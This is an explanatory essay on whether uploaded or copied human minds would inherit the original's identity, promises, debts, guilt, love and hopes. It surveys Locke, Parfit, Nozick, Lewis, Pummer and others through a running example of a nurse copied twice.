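# Would copies of human minds keep human loyalties, norms of justice and hopes?

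## What a copied mind would be, and three ways an attachment could carry over

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed technique for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it processes signals as that brain did. The result, called an emulation or upload, would be software, so anyone who had it could copy it. No one has yet emulated a human brain, but philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about whether emulation is feasible, whether an upload would be conscious, and whether the upload would be the person whose brain was scanned.

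That person would have had attachments, meaning lasting commitments of feeling and conduct to a person, a group, a norm or a hoped-for outcome. A copy made from an accurate scan would presumably wake up with the same thoughts and concerns. It is harder to say whether the copy would owe the same debts, belong to the same groups or still care about the same people ten years later, and these are separate questions.

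### From a brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. Researchers first record the living brain's activity to learn how its cells behave. After death, they map its structure by chemically fixing the tissue, cutting it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, imaging the slices and tracing which neurons connect to which. Then they build a model from both sets of data, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. Making a second copy would only require loading the same file on another machine.

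"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". For Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A diary model may also write warmly about a brother because the diary entries about him were warm, whereas an emulation's warmth would come from whatever produced the original person's warmth.

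Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they treat faithfulness as a separate measurement. A model could therefore qualify as a whole brain emulation and still fail to reproduce a person's temper or loyalties. They deliberately leave aside whether personality would survive the process.

All of this is far off for humans. By one count, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer plan to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, and a model trained on a hundred people does not copy any one of them. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital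 Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) considers a model that would recreate one brain and keep learning as its owner would, but the technology for that does not exist yet.

There is more than one imagined route from brain to computer. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three:

- In gradual replacement, tiny machines attach themselves to neurons, learn how each one behaves and take over its work, until no biological neuron is left.
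- In scan-and-destroy, technicians freeze the brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer. The brain does not survive.
- In scan-and-keep, some very fine-grained imaging method records the brain from outside and leaves it unharmed. Chalmers saw no such method on the horizon.

For attachments, the practical difference between the procedures is how many people exist afterwards. Gradual replacement leaves one, and others may not notice the change. Scan-and-destroy leaves no original, only one person for each time someone runs the file. Scan-and-keep leaves the original and any number of copies, all remembering the same job, house and husband. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-destroy deserve the same verdict on whether the person survives. They mostly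 set aside scan-and-keep, the case that causes the most trouble for promises and friendships.

### The same, or exactly alike

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, uses billiard balls to distinguish two of the meanings of "identity". Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, which means exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball. Qualitative identity can also come in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. On the standard account, numerical identity has no such degrees. It holds only between a thing and itself, and if A and B are numerically identical, anything true of A must be true of B.

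Parfit's story of a man who meets his own living replica shows how to test for that last condition. The man pinches himself and the replica feels nothing, so they are two people, however alike.

Copying raises a problem about identity. Call the person before the scan M, the person who gets up off the table A, and the copy B. If M is A, and M is also B, then A is B. But A and B are two people, as the pinch shows. So if there was only one person on the table to begin with, at most one of them can be M. Philosophers call this the problem of fission, in which two or more people each continue one earlier person's mental life. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, surgeons transplant the two halves of one brain into two empty heads. Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, each with an equally good claim to be the patient.

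An original mind and its copies will not stay alike. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky imagines tens of thousands of people having digital copies made. Each copy at first thinks just like the person it came from, but then their experiences and ways of thinking drift apart. This growing difference is called divergence, whether it comes from separate experiences or from someone deliberately altering one of the minds. Divergence does not turn one person into two, because copies that somehow stayed exactly alike for a century would still be two people, and someone who changes a great deal in middle age is still one person.

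People also use "identity" in an everyday sense when they talk about national or ethnic identity. In the encyclopedia's account, this is roughly the group a person takes herself to belong to and the importance she attaches to it. She can be wrong about it. Someone convinced he is Napoleon may consider being an emperor central to who he is. A copy could likewise feel that it belongs to a group that has never accepted it as a member.

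### What might carry over

The attachments are of several kinds. People belong to an identity group, such as a nation, a faith or a union, when they see membership as part of who they are and, usually, the other members see them as part of the group. A norm of justice is a rule about what people owe one another, which someone tries to follow and resents others for breaking. To hope for something is to want it, think it possible but not certain, and let that guide one's thoughts or efforts. To love someone is to care how that particular person's life goes, not merely to like qualities that somebody else might share. A promise gives someone a claim on what the promiser will do, which normally only the recipient can waive.

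For any of these, "would the copy keep it?" could mean three things:

1. Does the copy start out with the same disposition, that is, the same tendency to feel, think and act?
2. Do the claims and relationships behind the disposition pass to the copy?
3. Do the disposition and the ties last, once the copies live apart, multiply and perhaps compete?

A distinction from Chalmers helps explain why the answers can differ. Some properties depend only on how the parts of a system affect one another, and a good enough computer model will share them. A simulated computer, for example, is a computer. Other properties don't carry over to a simulation, which is why a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Chalmers argues that consciousness is a property of the first kind. He thinks being a particular person is not, because a perfect twin would share that person's whole organization and still be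 someone else.

A person's tendency to worry about her brother seems likely to carry over to a copy, because it lies in how her brain responds to things, and a faithful emulation would reproduce that. A debt may not carry over in the same way, because it depends on what happened between two people, and a scan of one person's head captures at most her memory of it.

Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, no feelings would carry over to a copy, and love would be affected most. But Karnofsky points out that unconscious copies would still believe they were conscious and could set up communities to preserve the values they cared about, so there would still be behavior to explain and predict.

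Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, tells a story in which the answers differ. A scanner makes a replica of him without killing him, and he then learns that he is about to die. The replica tells him not to worry, since the replica will look after his children and write the book he has planned. All of Parfit's dispositions have carried over. Parfit then supposes that he committed a crime before the scan. The police catch the replica, whom Parfit names Backup, and the judge sentences him to life in prison because he has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup objects that he cannot deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed. Parfit expected most people to side with Backup.

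So the copy has all of the father's devotion but, on the common reaction, none of his guilt. (Parfit himself thought this reaction rests on a mistaken belief about what persons are.) The copy may also lack a claim to the good things in the original's life. Chalmers thinks it natural to say that when the original survives, he keeps his possessions and his friends, and the copy has no such right to them. Parfit's story also leaves open whether Backup will still be putting those children to bed in five years.

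Asking the copy would not settle who owes what, either. The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment in which two people wake up in the two identical boxes of a duplicating machine. Each believes, for the same reasons, that he is the one who walked in, and one of them is wrong. If a copy sincerely says "I promised", that is good evidence about the copy's disposition, but it doesn't show who made the promise.

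### Mara on Tuesday

An example with more ordinary stakes is Mara, a nurse and union member who belongs to a language minority. She owes $2,000 and has promised to care for her brother. She hopes her town's river will one day be clean, and she hopes to see her daughter graduate. On Monday a clinic scans her brain without harming it, and on Tuesday she wakes up alongside two copies. Suppose the scan was accurate and each copy has a robotic or virtual body that lets it talk, work and earn money. All three remember the promise and worry about the debt.

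Mara's attachments do not all carry over to three people in the same way. If the river gets clean, all three get what they hoped for. The brother might be glad of three carers, or he might want only the sister he grew up with. The creditor lent one sum and would presumably be content to be repaid once. Union rules give members rights and duties, but nobody wrote them for a member who becomes three people. Mara's hope about her daughter is ambiguous, though she had no reason to notice this on Sunday. She may have hoped that the girl would graduate with her mother watching, which any of the three might satisfy, or that she herself would be there.

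### Evidence about something that does not exist

Nobody can interview Mara's copies, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of it bear on different questions.

Philosophical argument applies mainly to claims and relationships. It can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, as the argument about M, A and B does. Philosophers dispute what else imagined cases can establish. Some object that the concept of a person depends on ordinary facts and may not apply in a story that removes them. Parfit agreed, but he still used such stories to find out what people believe, without concluding that those beliefs were true.

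Surveys and experiments serve the same purpose with more people and fewer assumptions about what "most of us" would say. Their results also matter because some ties depend partly on other people's acceptance. If Mara's colleagues refuse to treat a copy as one of them, the copy has lost something real, whatever the correct theory of identity. But people who judge a copy in a story may change their minds when they meet a real one. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. If he is right, current surveys could be a poor guide to what people will think by then.

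Studies of the biological basis of loyalty and affection indicate what a scan would have to capture to reproduce the starting disposition. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and signalling peptides among the things that might be necessary, but no one yet knows which of them are.

Three stand-ins for copies offer evidence about what happens after Tuesday. Identical twins show how two people who began very much alike treat each other and how far they grow apart, though twins have never shared a memory of being one adult with one brother and one debt. Experiments on groups show how quickly people form loyalties to new companions, which bears on whether a copy would keep its old ones. Software imitations of real people are the nearest thing to a copy that anyone can test, since researchers can put the same questions to the person and to the program.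 Like the diary model, these imitations are simulations in the strict sense, so they may match the person's answers without having anything like the person's reasons.

No twin study or laboratory group is close in scale to a society where thousands of Maras compete for the same nursing jobs, and the only writing about such a society is forecasting. Forecasters apply findings about ordinary people from economics and the social sciences to copies. They therefore assume that copies would respond to wages, rivals and relatives much as ordinary people do.

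## Philosophical arguments on whether a copy is the same person

In 1694 the English philosopher John Locke imagined the soul of a prince moving into the body of a cobbler and bringing the prince's memories with it. The neighbours would still see the cobbler, and Locke agreed that he was the same *man*, meaning the same human animal. But Locke thought he was now the same *person* as the prince, and answerable only for what the prince had done. As David Shoemaker and Kevin Tobia explain in their survey *Personal Identity*, Locke used "person" as a "forensic term" for whoever deserves the reward or punishment for an action. He had in mind the Last Judgment, where a just God has to sentence the one who sinned and not somebody who resembles him.

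For Locke, someone is the person who committed a sin if he is conscious of it as his own, and most readers have taken this to mean that he remembers it. Mara's two copies pass this test, because on Tuesday they remember her life as clearly as she does.

But memory alone is a poor test of identity. Thomas Reid pointed out that a man at forty might remember being ten, and at eighty remember being forty but not being ten. Locke's test then makes him both the same person as the boy and not the same person. Joseph Butler objected that a memory is real only if the event happened to the person remembering it, so the test already presupposes identity.

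Later philosophers repaired the test by counting overlapping chains of memories and adding intentions, beliefs and traits of character. They also defined "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience it comes from may have been someone else's. On the repaired theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if only that later person is psychologically continuous with the earlier one. The theory requires uniqueness because two duplicates could both be continuous with the same earlier person.

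### The duplication proof

The problem of fission also arises between the two copies, even if we ignore the woman on the table. Call Mara before the scan M, and call Tuesday's two copies C and D. Suppose psychological continuity alone were enough to make someone the same person.

1. M is identical to C, because C continues M's mental life.
2. M is identical to D, for the same reason.
3. If M is identical to C and M is identical to D, then C is identical to D.
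4. C is not identical to D. C may be asleep while D is reading the paper.

As before, one of the first two lines must be false. But the clinic ran C and D from the same file on the same kind of machine, so neither has a better claim to be Mara. Presumably both lines are false, and neither copy is Mara.

A slightly different case makes that harder to accept. Suppose the scan had killed Mara and the clinic had started only C. Anyone drawn to Locke's idea would want to say that Mara had survived as C. It is odd that also starting D in the next room should change this.

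### Staying with the body

Bernard Williams, who brought the problem into modern philosophy in the 1950s, argued that memory and character are never enough for a person to survive, and that survival requires some continuity of the body. In his story, a man called Charles wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, the Gunpowder Plot conspirator, and everything he says fits the historical records. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time, and they can't both be Fawkes. Williams thought it would be better to say that both had become very like him. He thought the same had to be true if it happened only to Charles, since whether Charles is Fawkes shouldn't depend on what happens to Robert.

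If Williams was right, Mara is the woman who gets up off the table, and C and D are new people very much like her.

But bodies can divide too, as amoebas do, and Lefty and Righty each wake up with half of one patient's brain. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, states what he considers the better version of the bodily view: someone today is the same person as someone in the past if enough of the past person's brain still exists and is now the living brain of the person today. He then has to add that this continuity must not have branched, so the bodily view also needs a rule against duplicates. Williams's answer to the problem of division was that anyone who carefully traces an amoeba's history will find the split, whereas one could trace Charles's whole history without learning of Robert. That contrast is weak for emulations, because the clinic's logs would presumably show how many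 times anyone had run the file.

Animalism, a more recent relative of the bodily view, holds that each of us is a human organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does. In animalists' best argument, Mara sits in a chair thinking about her brother. A human animal with a working brain sits in the same chair, so presumably it is thinking about him too. If Mara is not that animal, two thinkers share the chair and have all the same thoughts, which is absurd. Animalists can also say, as most people would, that Mara was once a fetus. This is hard to say for anyone who thinks a person is essentially a bundle of memories and plans.

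Animalists hold that C and D cannot be Mara because they are not organisms. The number of copies makes no difference, nor does whether Mara survives the scan. Eric Olson, the best-known animalist, describes an uploaded person as psychologically but not biologically human.

Animalism has more difficulty with Locke's question. If two people swapped brains, most of us would say that the one with Mara's psychology owned her house and was responsible for what she did, whichever animal that was. Olson accepts this. According to Shoemaker and Tobia, he holds that our identity follows the animal, while the relation that matters for ownership and responsibility seems to follow the psychology. An animalist can therefore consistently say that C is not Mara but is answerable for something Mara did. This makes animalism safer as a theory of what we are, but much less informative about what a copy takes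 over from the original.

### The closest continuer

In 1981, Robert Nozick accepted what Williams had found intolerable, that whether someone is Mara can depend on who else exists. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. If a few members had gone on meeting in Istanbul, believing all the others were dead, they would naturally have thought of themselves as the Vienna Circle in exile. If they had then learned that a larger group had been meeting in America all along, they would have had to admit that they were only an offshoot.

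Nozick's rule for people works the same way. To be Mara on Tuesday, someone must have developed from Monday's Mara, be close enough to her, and be closer to her than anyone else is. This gives four kinds of case.

| Who exists on Tuesday | Who is Mara, on Nozick's rule |
|---|---|
| The woman on the table and two copies | The woman on the table, who has both the mind and the body |
| One copy, the scan having killed the original | The copy, if an emulation counts as close enough |
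| Two equally good copies, the scan having killed the original | Nobody, because the copies tie |
| Only a model trained on her diary | Nobody, because nothing is close enough |

So in the story as told, C and D are new people. But if the scan had gone badly and D's machine had failed to start, C would have been Mara.

Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptably "extrinsic", meaning that it makes someone's survival depend on things outside her. In the third case, C could examine every memory she has and still not know whether she was Mara. She would have to ask the clinic about D. If the technician starts D a year late, it is hard to believe that C stops being Mara then.

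Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends the rule as a serious theory of what persons are, rather than just a practical convention. On his reading, Nozick deliberately brought in outside facts to solve a problem that no theory confined to facts inside the person can solve. That logic seems right, since C and D are the same inside. But the rule fits clubs better than people, because the members in Istanbul lose only a title, not their lives, when they hear about the group in America.

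### Three Maras all along

In 1976, David Lewis challenged an unstated assumption in the proof, that M is the name of one person. He thought of people as spread out in time and made up of stages. People who will later separate can share their early stages, just as two roads can share a few miles before they split.

On this view, three people shared one body in the clinic's waiting room on Monday. Each of Tuesday's women is one of them and has been since birth. Lines 1 and 2 of the proof are both true because "M" refers to one person in line 1 and another in line 2, so it no longer follows that C is D. All three women can say "I grew up in this town" and mean it literally.

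David Lewis held that if one person later splits into two, there were two people all along, sharing one body until the split. The obvious objection is that the number of people in a clinic's waiting room on Monday then depends on what happens later. If someone finds a patient's brain scan in 2090 and runs it a thousand times, a thousand more people were in that room. Lewis replied that for ordinary purposes we count people who share a body as one, just as we say that someone who crosses the shared stretch of two roads has crossed one road, so the receptionist was right to count one patient.

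Mara's thoughts on Monday pose a harder problem for Lewis's account. Suppose she hoped to be alive at the end of the week, and D's machine fails for good on Wednesday. D's hope has then failed, while the other two women's hopes haven't. But only one hope was in anyone's mind on Monday, and it isn't clear how it could have been about D in particular. The philosopher Mark Walker also rejects Lewis's account, which he calls "multiple occupancy", in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020).

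### Relation R, and identity that branches

Parfit argued that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. It is strong when there are at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Unlike numerical identity, Relation R can hold between one person and several later people, and it can vary in degree because connectedness does.

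The argument goes through a divided brain:

- A man is dying, and doctors move half of his brain, which holds enough of his mental life, into a new body. He survives.
- If they move both halves, the result is Lefty and Righty. His relation to each of them is just what it would have been if the other operation had failed.
- By the duplication proof he can't be both of them, and there is no reason for him to be one rather than the other. So he is neither.
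- Yet he would be wrong to look on this as death, because nothing has gone missing from his relation to either of them. All that has changed is that there are two.

If Parfit is right, identity seemed to matter only because in ordinary life it always accompanies Relation R. He applies this to the story in which he is about to die and his replica promises to look after his children. He thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find the prospect almost as bad as ordinary death.

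So C and D are not, strictly speaking, Mara, but Parfit would say this matters little. On his view, if a bus kills Mara on her way home from the clinic, she loses much less than she would have lost by dying on Sunday.

Whether a copy is the same person depends heavily on what counts as "the right kind of cause". In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes a narrow view, which requires the mental links to run through one continuing brain, from a wide view, which accepts any causal route. Parfit accepted any reliable cause, so a scan would qualify. On the narrow view, which Weber thinks has the best claim to be the standard one, C and D fail and only the woman on the table continues Mara's life.

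Relation R concerns what a person has reason to care about when looking ahead, so it can't settle how rights and property should be divided among copies. Chalmers points out that if someone survives as both a biological person and an upload, it becomes uncomfortable to ask whether the two have the same rights. Mara, for example, can stand in Relation R to three people, but the relation doesn't determine which of them should get her only flat.

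Michael Cerullo thinks Parfit conceded too much by leaving out consciousness. Cerullo's theory of branching identity allows one stream of consciousness to continue in several minds at once. As a cautious rule, he requires each branch to keep at least half of the earlier mind's psychological structure, a figure based on surgical patients who still seem to be themselves after losing one hemisphere of the brain. All three of Tuesday's women would then be full continuations of Monday's, and C would remain one even after D was started, which is an advantage over Nozick's rule.

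It is less clear what the theory adds to Parfit's. If "the same consciousness" means numerical identity, the duplication proof still applies to it. If it means something looser, there has to be a difference between Mara's stream continuing in D and a new stream starting in D with Mara's memories, even though D would report the same thing in both cases.

### Persons as types

Philosophers distinguish a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. Burning one copy does not harm the novel. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) applies this distinction to people and argues that uploading preserves the type but not the token. Both matter, and a person might reasonably think that saving the type was worth losing the token.

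In the later paper, Walker uses criminal punishment to argue for the type view. The rule that a person does not survive splitting in two does look dangerous in criminal cases, because it implies that if a thief split, neither of the resulting people would have committed the theft.

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a text, rather than a particular concrete thing, like a brain. A person could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of personal identity all treat the mind as concrete, so he concludes that they are incompatible with uploading.

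On the type view, C, D and the woman on the table are all Mara. The proof doesn't refute this view, because "is" in lines 1 and 2 now means "is an instance of", and two instances of one type can be distinct.

But only a token such as C can feel pain, not the type, and most people who dread death presumably dread the end of the token. C and D will also keep changing, unlike printed copies of a novel. By Friday they will have different memories, and anyone who defends this view has to say how different they can get before they stop being instances of Mara. Requiring an exact match would break up the type within seconds of the copies waking, but a looser standard might include a stranger who happened to resemble her.

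### Pruss and the sealed envelope

In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, Pruss (2006) argues against every theory that lets a person survive by having their psychology copied. He imagines a machine called the Combiner, which reads two brains bit by bit, destroys them as it goes and writes a single new brain. Where the two bits agree, it writes that bit. Where they differ, it writes the first brain's bit on setting X and the second brain's bit on setting Y.

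When the device is used on two ordinary people, setting X makes the new brain a copy of the first person's, so according to the psychological theory the first person survives and the second dies. Setting Y copies the second person's brain instead, and the outcomes are reversed.

The machine could be given two people whose brains are exactly alike. Pruss suggests the products of an earlier fission, and C and D would qualify at the moment they start up. Because every bit matches, the machine never checks the setting, which could be written on a slip of paper in a sealed envelope that nobody opens. Yet if the psychological theory is true, what is written on the slip determines whether C or D is still alive. Pruss finds this absurd and concludes that the theory is false.

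One reply is that neither C nor D survives, because the machine has merged them and a ban on branching should cover mergers too. Pruss answers that on setting X, a difference in C's brain would have changed the result and a difference in D's would not, so the result is a copy of C alone. The merger reply also has the strange consequence that C dies because D matches her exactly, and would have survived if D had been very slightly different.

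Another reply is that both of them survive. Pruss responds that on setting X the new brain matches D's only by coincidence. A man facing execution would not be much comforted to hear that an exact double on a distant planet was going to live.

That last answer is weaker for copies than for strangers, because the new brain's match with D's is no coincidence when C and D both came from Mara. A follower of Parfit could say that the new brain plainly continues Mara's mental life, and that there may be no fact about whether it continues C's or D's. So the argument is most of a problem for people who want psychological continuity to settle identity in every case. Pruss admitted he was "not entirely convinced" by it.

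He ends with a case in which a backup system finds two identical brain scans, keeps one and adds a note to duplicate it later. When an engineer restores two people from that file, nothing in the file determines which person continues which scan.

### Whether speed matters

Some philosophers think the main problem with Mara's copies is that they came from a scan. They would trust a procedure that replaced her neurons a few at a time.

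Chalmers sets out an argument on each side. The pessimist imagines a scan that creates an upload but leaves the original, Dave, unharmed. The upload isn't Dave, and destroying Dave's brain afterwards would hardly turn it into him, so the pessimist concludes that Dave doesn't survive a scan that destroys his brain either. The optimist imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. He is surely still Dave after one month, and each month's Dave is the same person as the last month's, so by transitivity the fully artificial Dave at the end is Dave. The optimist then shortens the intervals from months to hours to seconds, and finally replaces everything at once, arguing that no single step looks like the one that kills him.

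The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one is wrong. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He thinks the optimist's best defence is to treat a harmless scan as fission, and the pessimist's is to argue that the intermediate stages do something essential.

Wiley and Koene argue that speed and distance are irrelevant to whether a copy is the same person. Even gradual replacement would be fast, they point out, because finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second. Each neuron's function would also pass to a device some tens of microns away. If a move of microns is harmless, it is hard to see why a move across the room should be fatal. Any sharp limit on speed or distance looks arbitrary. Saying that identity fades gradually with speed or distance is no better, since two physically identical brains would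 then contain different mixtures of the old person and a new one.

Weber replies that we already think the speed of replacement matters to whether an ordinary thing stays the same. If a garage replaces a car's parts one by one over the years, the owner still has the same car, but if the mechanics throw out every part in one day and build the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A new part counts as part of the thing once it has been working in it for a while.

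Weber gives a toy model with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 of the 100 parts producing the next state at any moment have already settled in. The number falls to 85 at five replacements per unit, to 70 at ten, and to zero if all the parts are replaced at once. So gradual replacement involves one brain that slowly turns into silicon, while scan-and-copy involves two brains. If people need the same mental hardware to go on existing, they can survive only the gradual procedure.

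Weber accepts that at some borderline speeds it is unclear whether someone survived. He argues that this is no special objection, because we accept the same vagueness about cars and trees. The weak point is the argument's conditional premise, since someone who holds the wide view, on which any causal route is enough for survival, has no reason to care about hardware.

The two sides disagree about whether a difference in history can matter when it leaves no physical trace. Wiley and Koene think we should drop any distinction that nobody could ever detect. But such history does matter for banknotes, since a forgery that matches a real note atom for atom is still a forgery. If Weber is right, C and D are not Mara, however good the scan was. If Wiley and Koene are right, C and D have as good a claim to be Mara as a woman whose neurons the clinic had swapped over three months, at least as far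 as the method goes.

### A self without a history

In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (November 2026), Yoshizawa and Kanai leave history out of their account of the self. They focus mainly on artificial agents but intend the account to cover brains too. They define a functional self as having four components: treating some memories and commitments as one's own, autobiographical memory, a self-model with beliefs, and goals by which to judge how things turn out. A component counts only if changing it would change what the agent goes on to do.

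Two systems have the same functional self to the degree that these contents are alike and function in the same way, regardless of how each system acquired them. An autobiographical self could therefore survive a change of body, language or underlying machinery if its components and contents were preserved. A new agent given only a description of Mara's character, without her memories or commitments, would not be the same self.

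When C and D start up, they share one functional self with Monday's Mara, then diverge as their experiences differ. Yoshizawa and Kanai still treat each copy as a separate candidate for having a life that can go well or badly. They don't claim to settle numerical identity, so their view leaves open which of the three is Mara.

Yoshizawa and Kanai also propose an experiment comparing two agents. One has memories from its own past interactions. The other never had those interactions, but a third party has written the same contents into it in different words. Yoshizawa and Kanai predict that the two will behave alike in matters concerning themselves. If they don't, something other than their present contents is shaping their behaviour. The result would be evidence about whether a copy starts out with the original's dispositions, but not about whether it is the same person.

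The view is hardest to accept when applied to Locke's purposes. Someone could in principle write Mara's memories into a machine without scanning her, and the machine would have the same functional self as Mara. It would probably behave like her, but it would not have done anything it remembers doing. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow that history can still matter morally, for instance in judging what an intervention did to an earlier version of an agent, but they treat this as separate from whether the two versions are the same self.

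### Counting people before settling who they are

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that C and D are numerically identical. Walker treats them as two tokens, Cerullo as two branches, and Lewis as two people who used to overlap. Even Yoshizawa and Kanai, who give them one self at the start, count two separate subjects. So a hospital or court that accepted the copies as persons could count three women on Tuesday without first settling on a theory of identity. Any one of them could be hurt or sign a contract while the others were asleep.

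It is much less clear what C and D each take over from Monday. On Marya Schechtman's theory, as Shoemaker and Tobia present it, a person continues when someone now acts as the same focus of practical concerns as before and other people treat her that way. What C and D take over would then depend partly on how Mara's family and colleagues treat them. But if these people treat both C and D as Mara, the duplication proof applies again, so Schechtman's "same person" can't mean strict identity either.

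Shoemaker and Tobia suspect that our concerns about identity don't all depend on the same relation. Someone worried about being punished for another person's sins cares whether they have the sinner's memories, while someone in a dentist's chair cares whether their body is about to hurt. If so, "being Mara" is a bundle of things that have always come together in one woman, and a copy might get only some of them. C could have all of Mara's ambitions, for example, but no claim to her flat.

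## Promises, guilt, love, membership and hope after copying

Mara hopes the river will be clean, loves her daughter, and hopes to see her graduate. These attachments are about different kinds of things, and copying affects each differently, though they may feel much alike to Mara.

### What an attachment is about

The hope about the river concerns one particular river, but its content is general because it doesn't depend on who is hoping, so one clean river would satisfy all three women. Many norms of justice are general in the same way. If Mara thinks nobody should have to work an unpaid shift, C thinks so too, about the same shifts.

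Mara's love for her daughter is about a particular person. C loves the same girl, because C's thoughts about her come, through the scan, from Mara's years of living with her. Similarly, a student who learns Aristotle's name from a teacher can talk about Aristotle without having met him. But "my daughter" also describes the girl's relationship to the speaker. Mara gave birth to her and C did not, so C can be right about which girl she loves while it remains doubtful whether the girl is hers.

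The hope to see the girl graduate is about Mara herself. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry explained why such thoughts need separate treatment. He had once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he only stopped to fix the sack when he realised he was the shopper and thought "I am making a mess".

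The same year, David Lewis imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about what their world is like, but not which of the two gods he is. Lewis concluded that believing something about oneself means crediting oneself with a property, such as living on the tallest mountain. He treated desires the same way.

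Both papers apply easily to uploads, though neither is about them. All three women want to have the property of watching the girl graduate, so in Lewis's sense they want the same thing. But each woman gets her wish only if she herself is in the hall. C could read the clinic's complete records of all three women and still not know which one she was. If she found out that she was C, she would still want the same thing, but she would now know that C has to be in the hall for her to get it.

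Promises mix these kinds of content. Mara may want her brother to be cared for, which anyone could bring about, but she promised that *she* would do it.

### Who owes the $2,000

All three women feel they should repay Mara's creditor. There are at least four views of what they owe:

- Only the woman on the table owes anything, since she borrowed the money.
- Each of them owes $2,000.
- Each owes a third.
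- Each is liable for the full $2,000 until somebody has paid it.

Lawyers call the last arrangement joint and several liability, and it is common when several people sign for one loan. It seems the best fit here. If each woman owed $2,000 separately, the creditor would collect $6,000 on a loan of $2,000. Splitting the debt into thirds sounds fair to the women, but the creditor would lose money if D couldn't find work. Holding only the original liable works as long as she is around, but if the scan had killed her, nobody would owe anything, and people with large enough debts would have a reason to book a destructive scan.

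Shoemaker and Tobia suggest that if a lender swapped brains with another man, most people would say the borrower now owed the money to whoever had the lender's psychology. This is a reason to let claims follow the mind when there is only one possible claimant. If copying produced three possible lenders, the borrower would still owe the sum only once, and someone would have to decide who could accept it.

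The promise to the brother is different because he is owed care from a particular person. He might accept C in his sister's place, but that is up to him, since the promise was made to him. If he were copied too, it would be unclear who could release Mara. Each brother could presumably excuse her from looking after *him*, but she promised to look after only one man.

Parfit tells a related story about a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit a large estate. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, because by then he will no longer be the man she married. In middle age he does ask. His wife feels that he can't release her, because she gave her word to someone else. If she is right, even without copying, a person who changes enough over the years may lose the power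 to waive a promise made to them, and copies who live apart could lose it in the same way.

### Blaming a wrongdoer's copies

Guilt is harder to share out than debt, because one person's prison sentence doesn't count toward another's. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines a man who murders an old lady for cutting in front of him at the grocery store. A week later, after he has sincerely repented, a drunk driver hits him, and the accident leads to the standard kind of fission, which leaves two people, Lefty and Righty. Pummer asks what each of them deserves, assuming for the sake of argument that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it does nobody any good.

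If Lefty had been the only survivor, he would have been the killer and might have deserved twenty years. Pummer argues that Righty's survival can't reduce what Lefty deserves, and that the same holds for Righty, so both deserve twenty years. Lefty may object that somebody else did the killing. Pummer replies that Lefty would have been that person but for a "technicality" in the logic of identity, and that no murderer should escape punishment on a technicality.

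Parfit had asked whether the sentence should instead be ten years each. Pummer rejects this too, because it would halve Lefty's punishment through luck. But giving each person the full twenty years has an odd result. After ten rounds of division, 1,024 people would together deserve 20,480 years in prison, although nobody had done anything wrong since the murder.

*There's No Need to Rethink Desert* replies that people always deserve punishment *for* something, and all 1,024 people deserve it for the same murder. If a million copies of one murderer merged with a person who had committed a lesser crime, the resulting person would be answerable for two crimes rather than a million and one. This reply doesn't reduce the 20,480 years, but it stops the same crime from being counted repeatedly when copies recombine. Noonan (2025), in *No reason to doubt desert*, instead defends desert by rejecting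 Pummer's premise that the number of people who deserve a harsher sentence affects how severe a common sentence should be.

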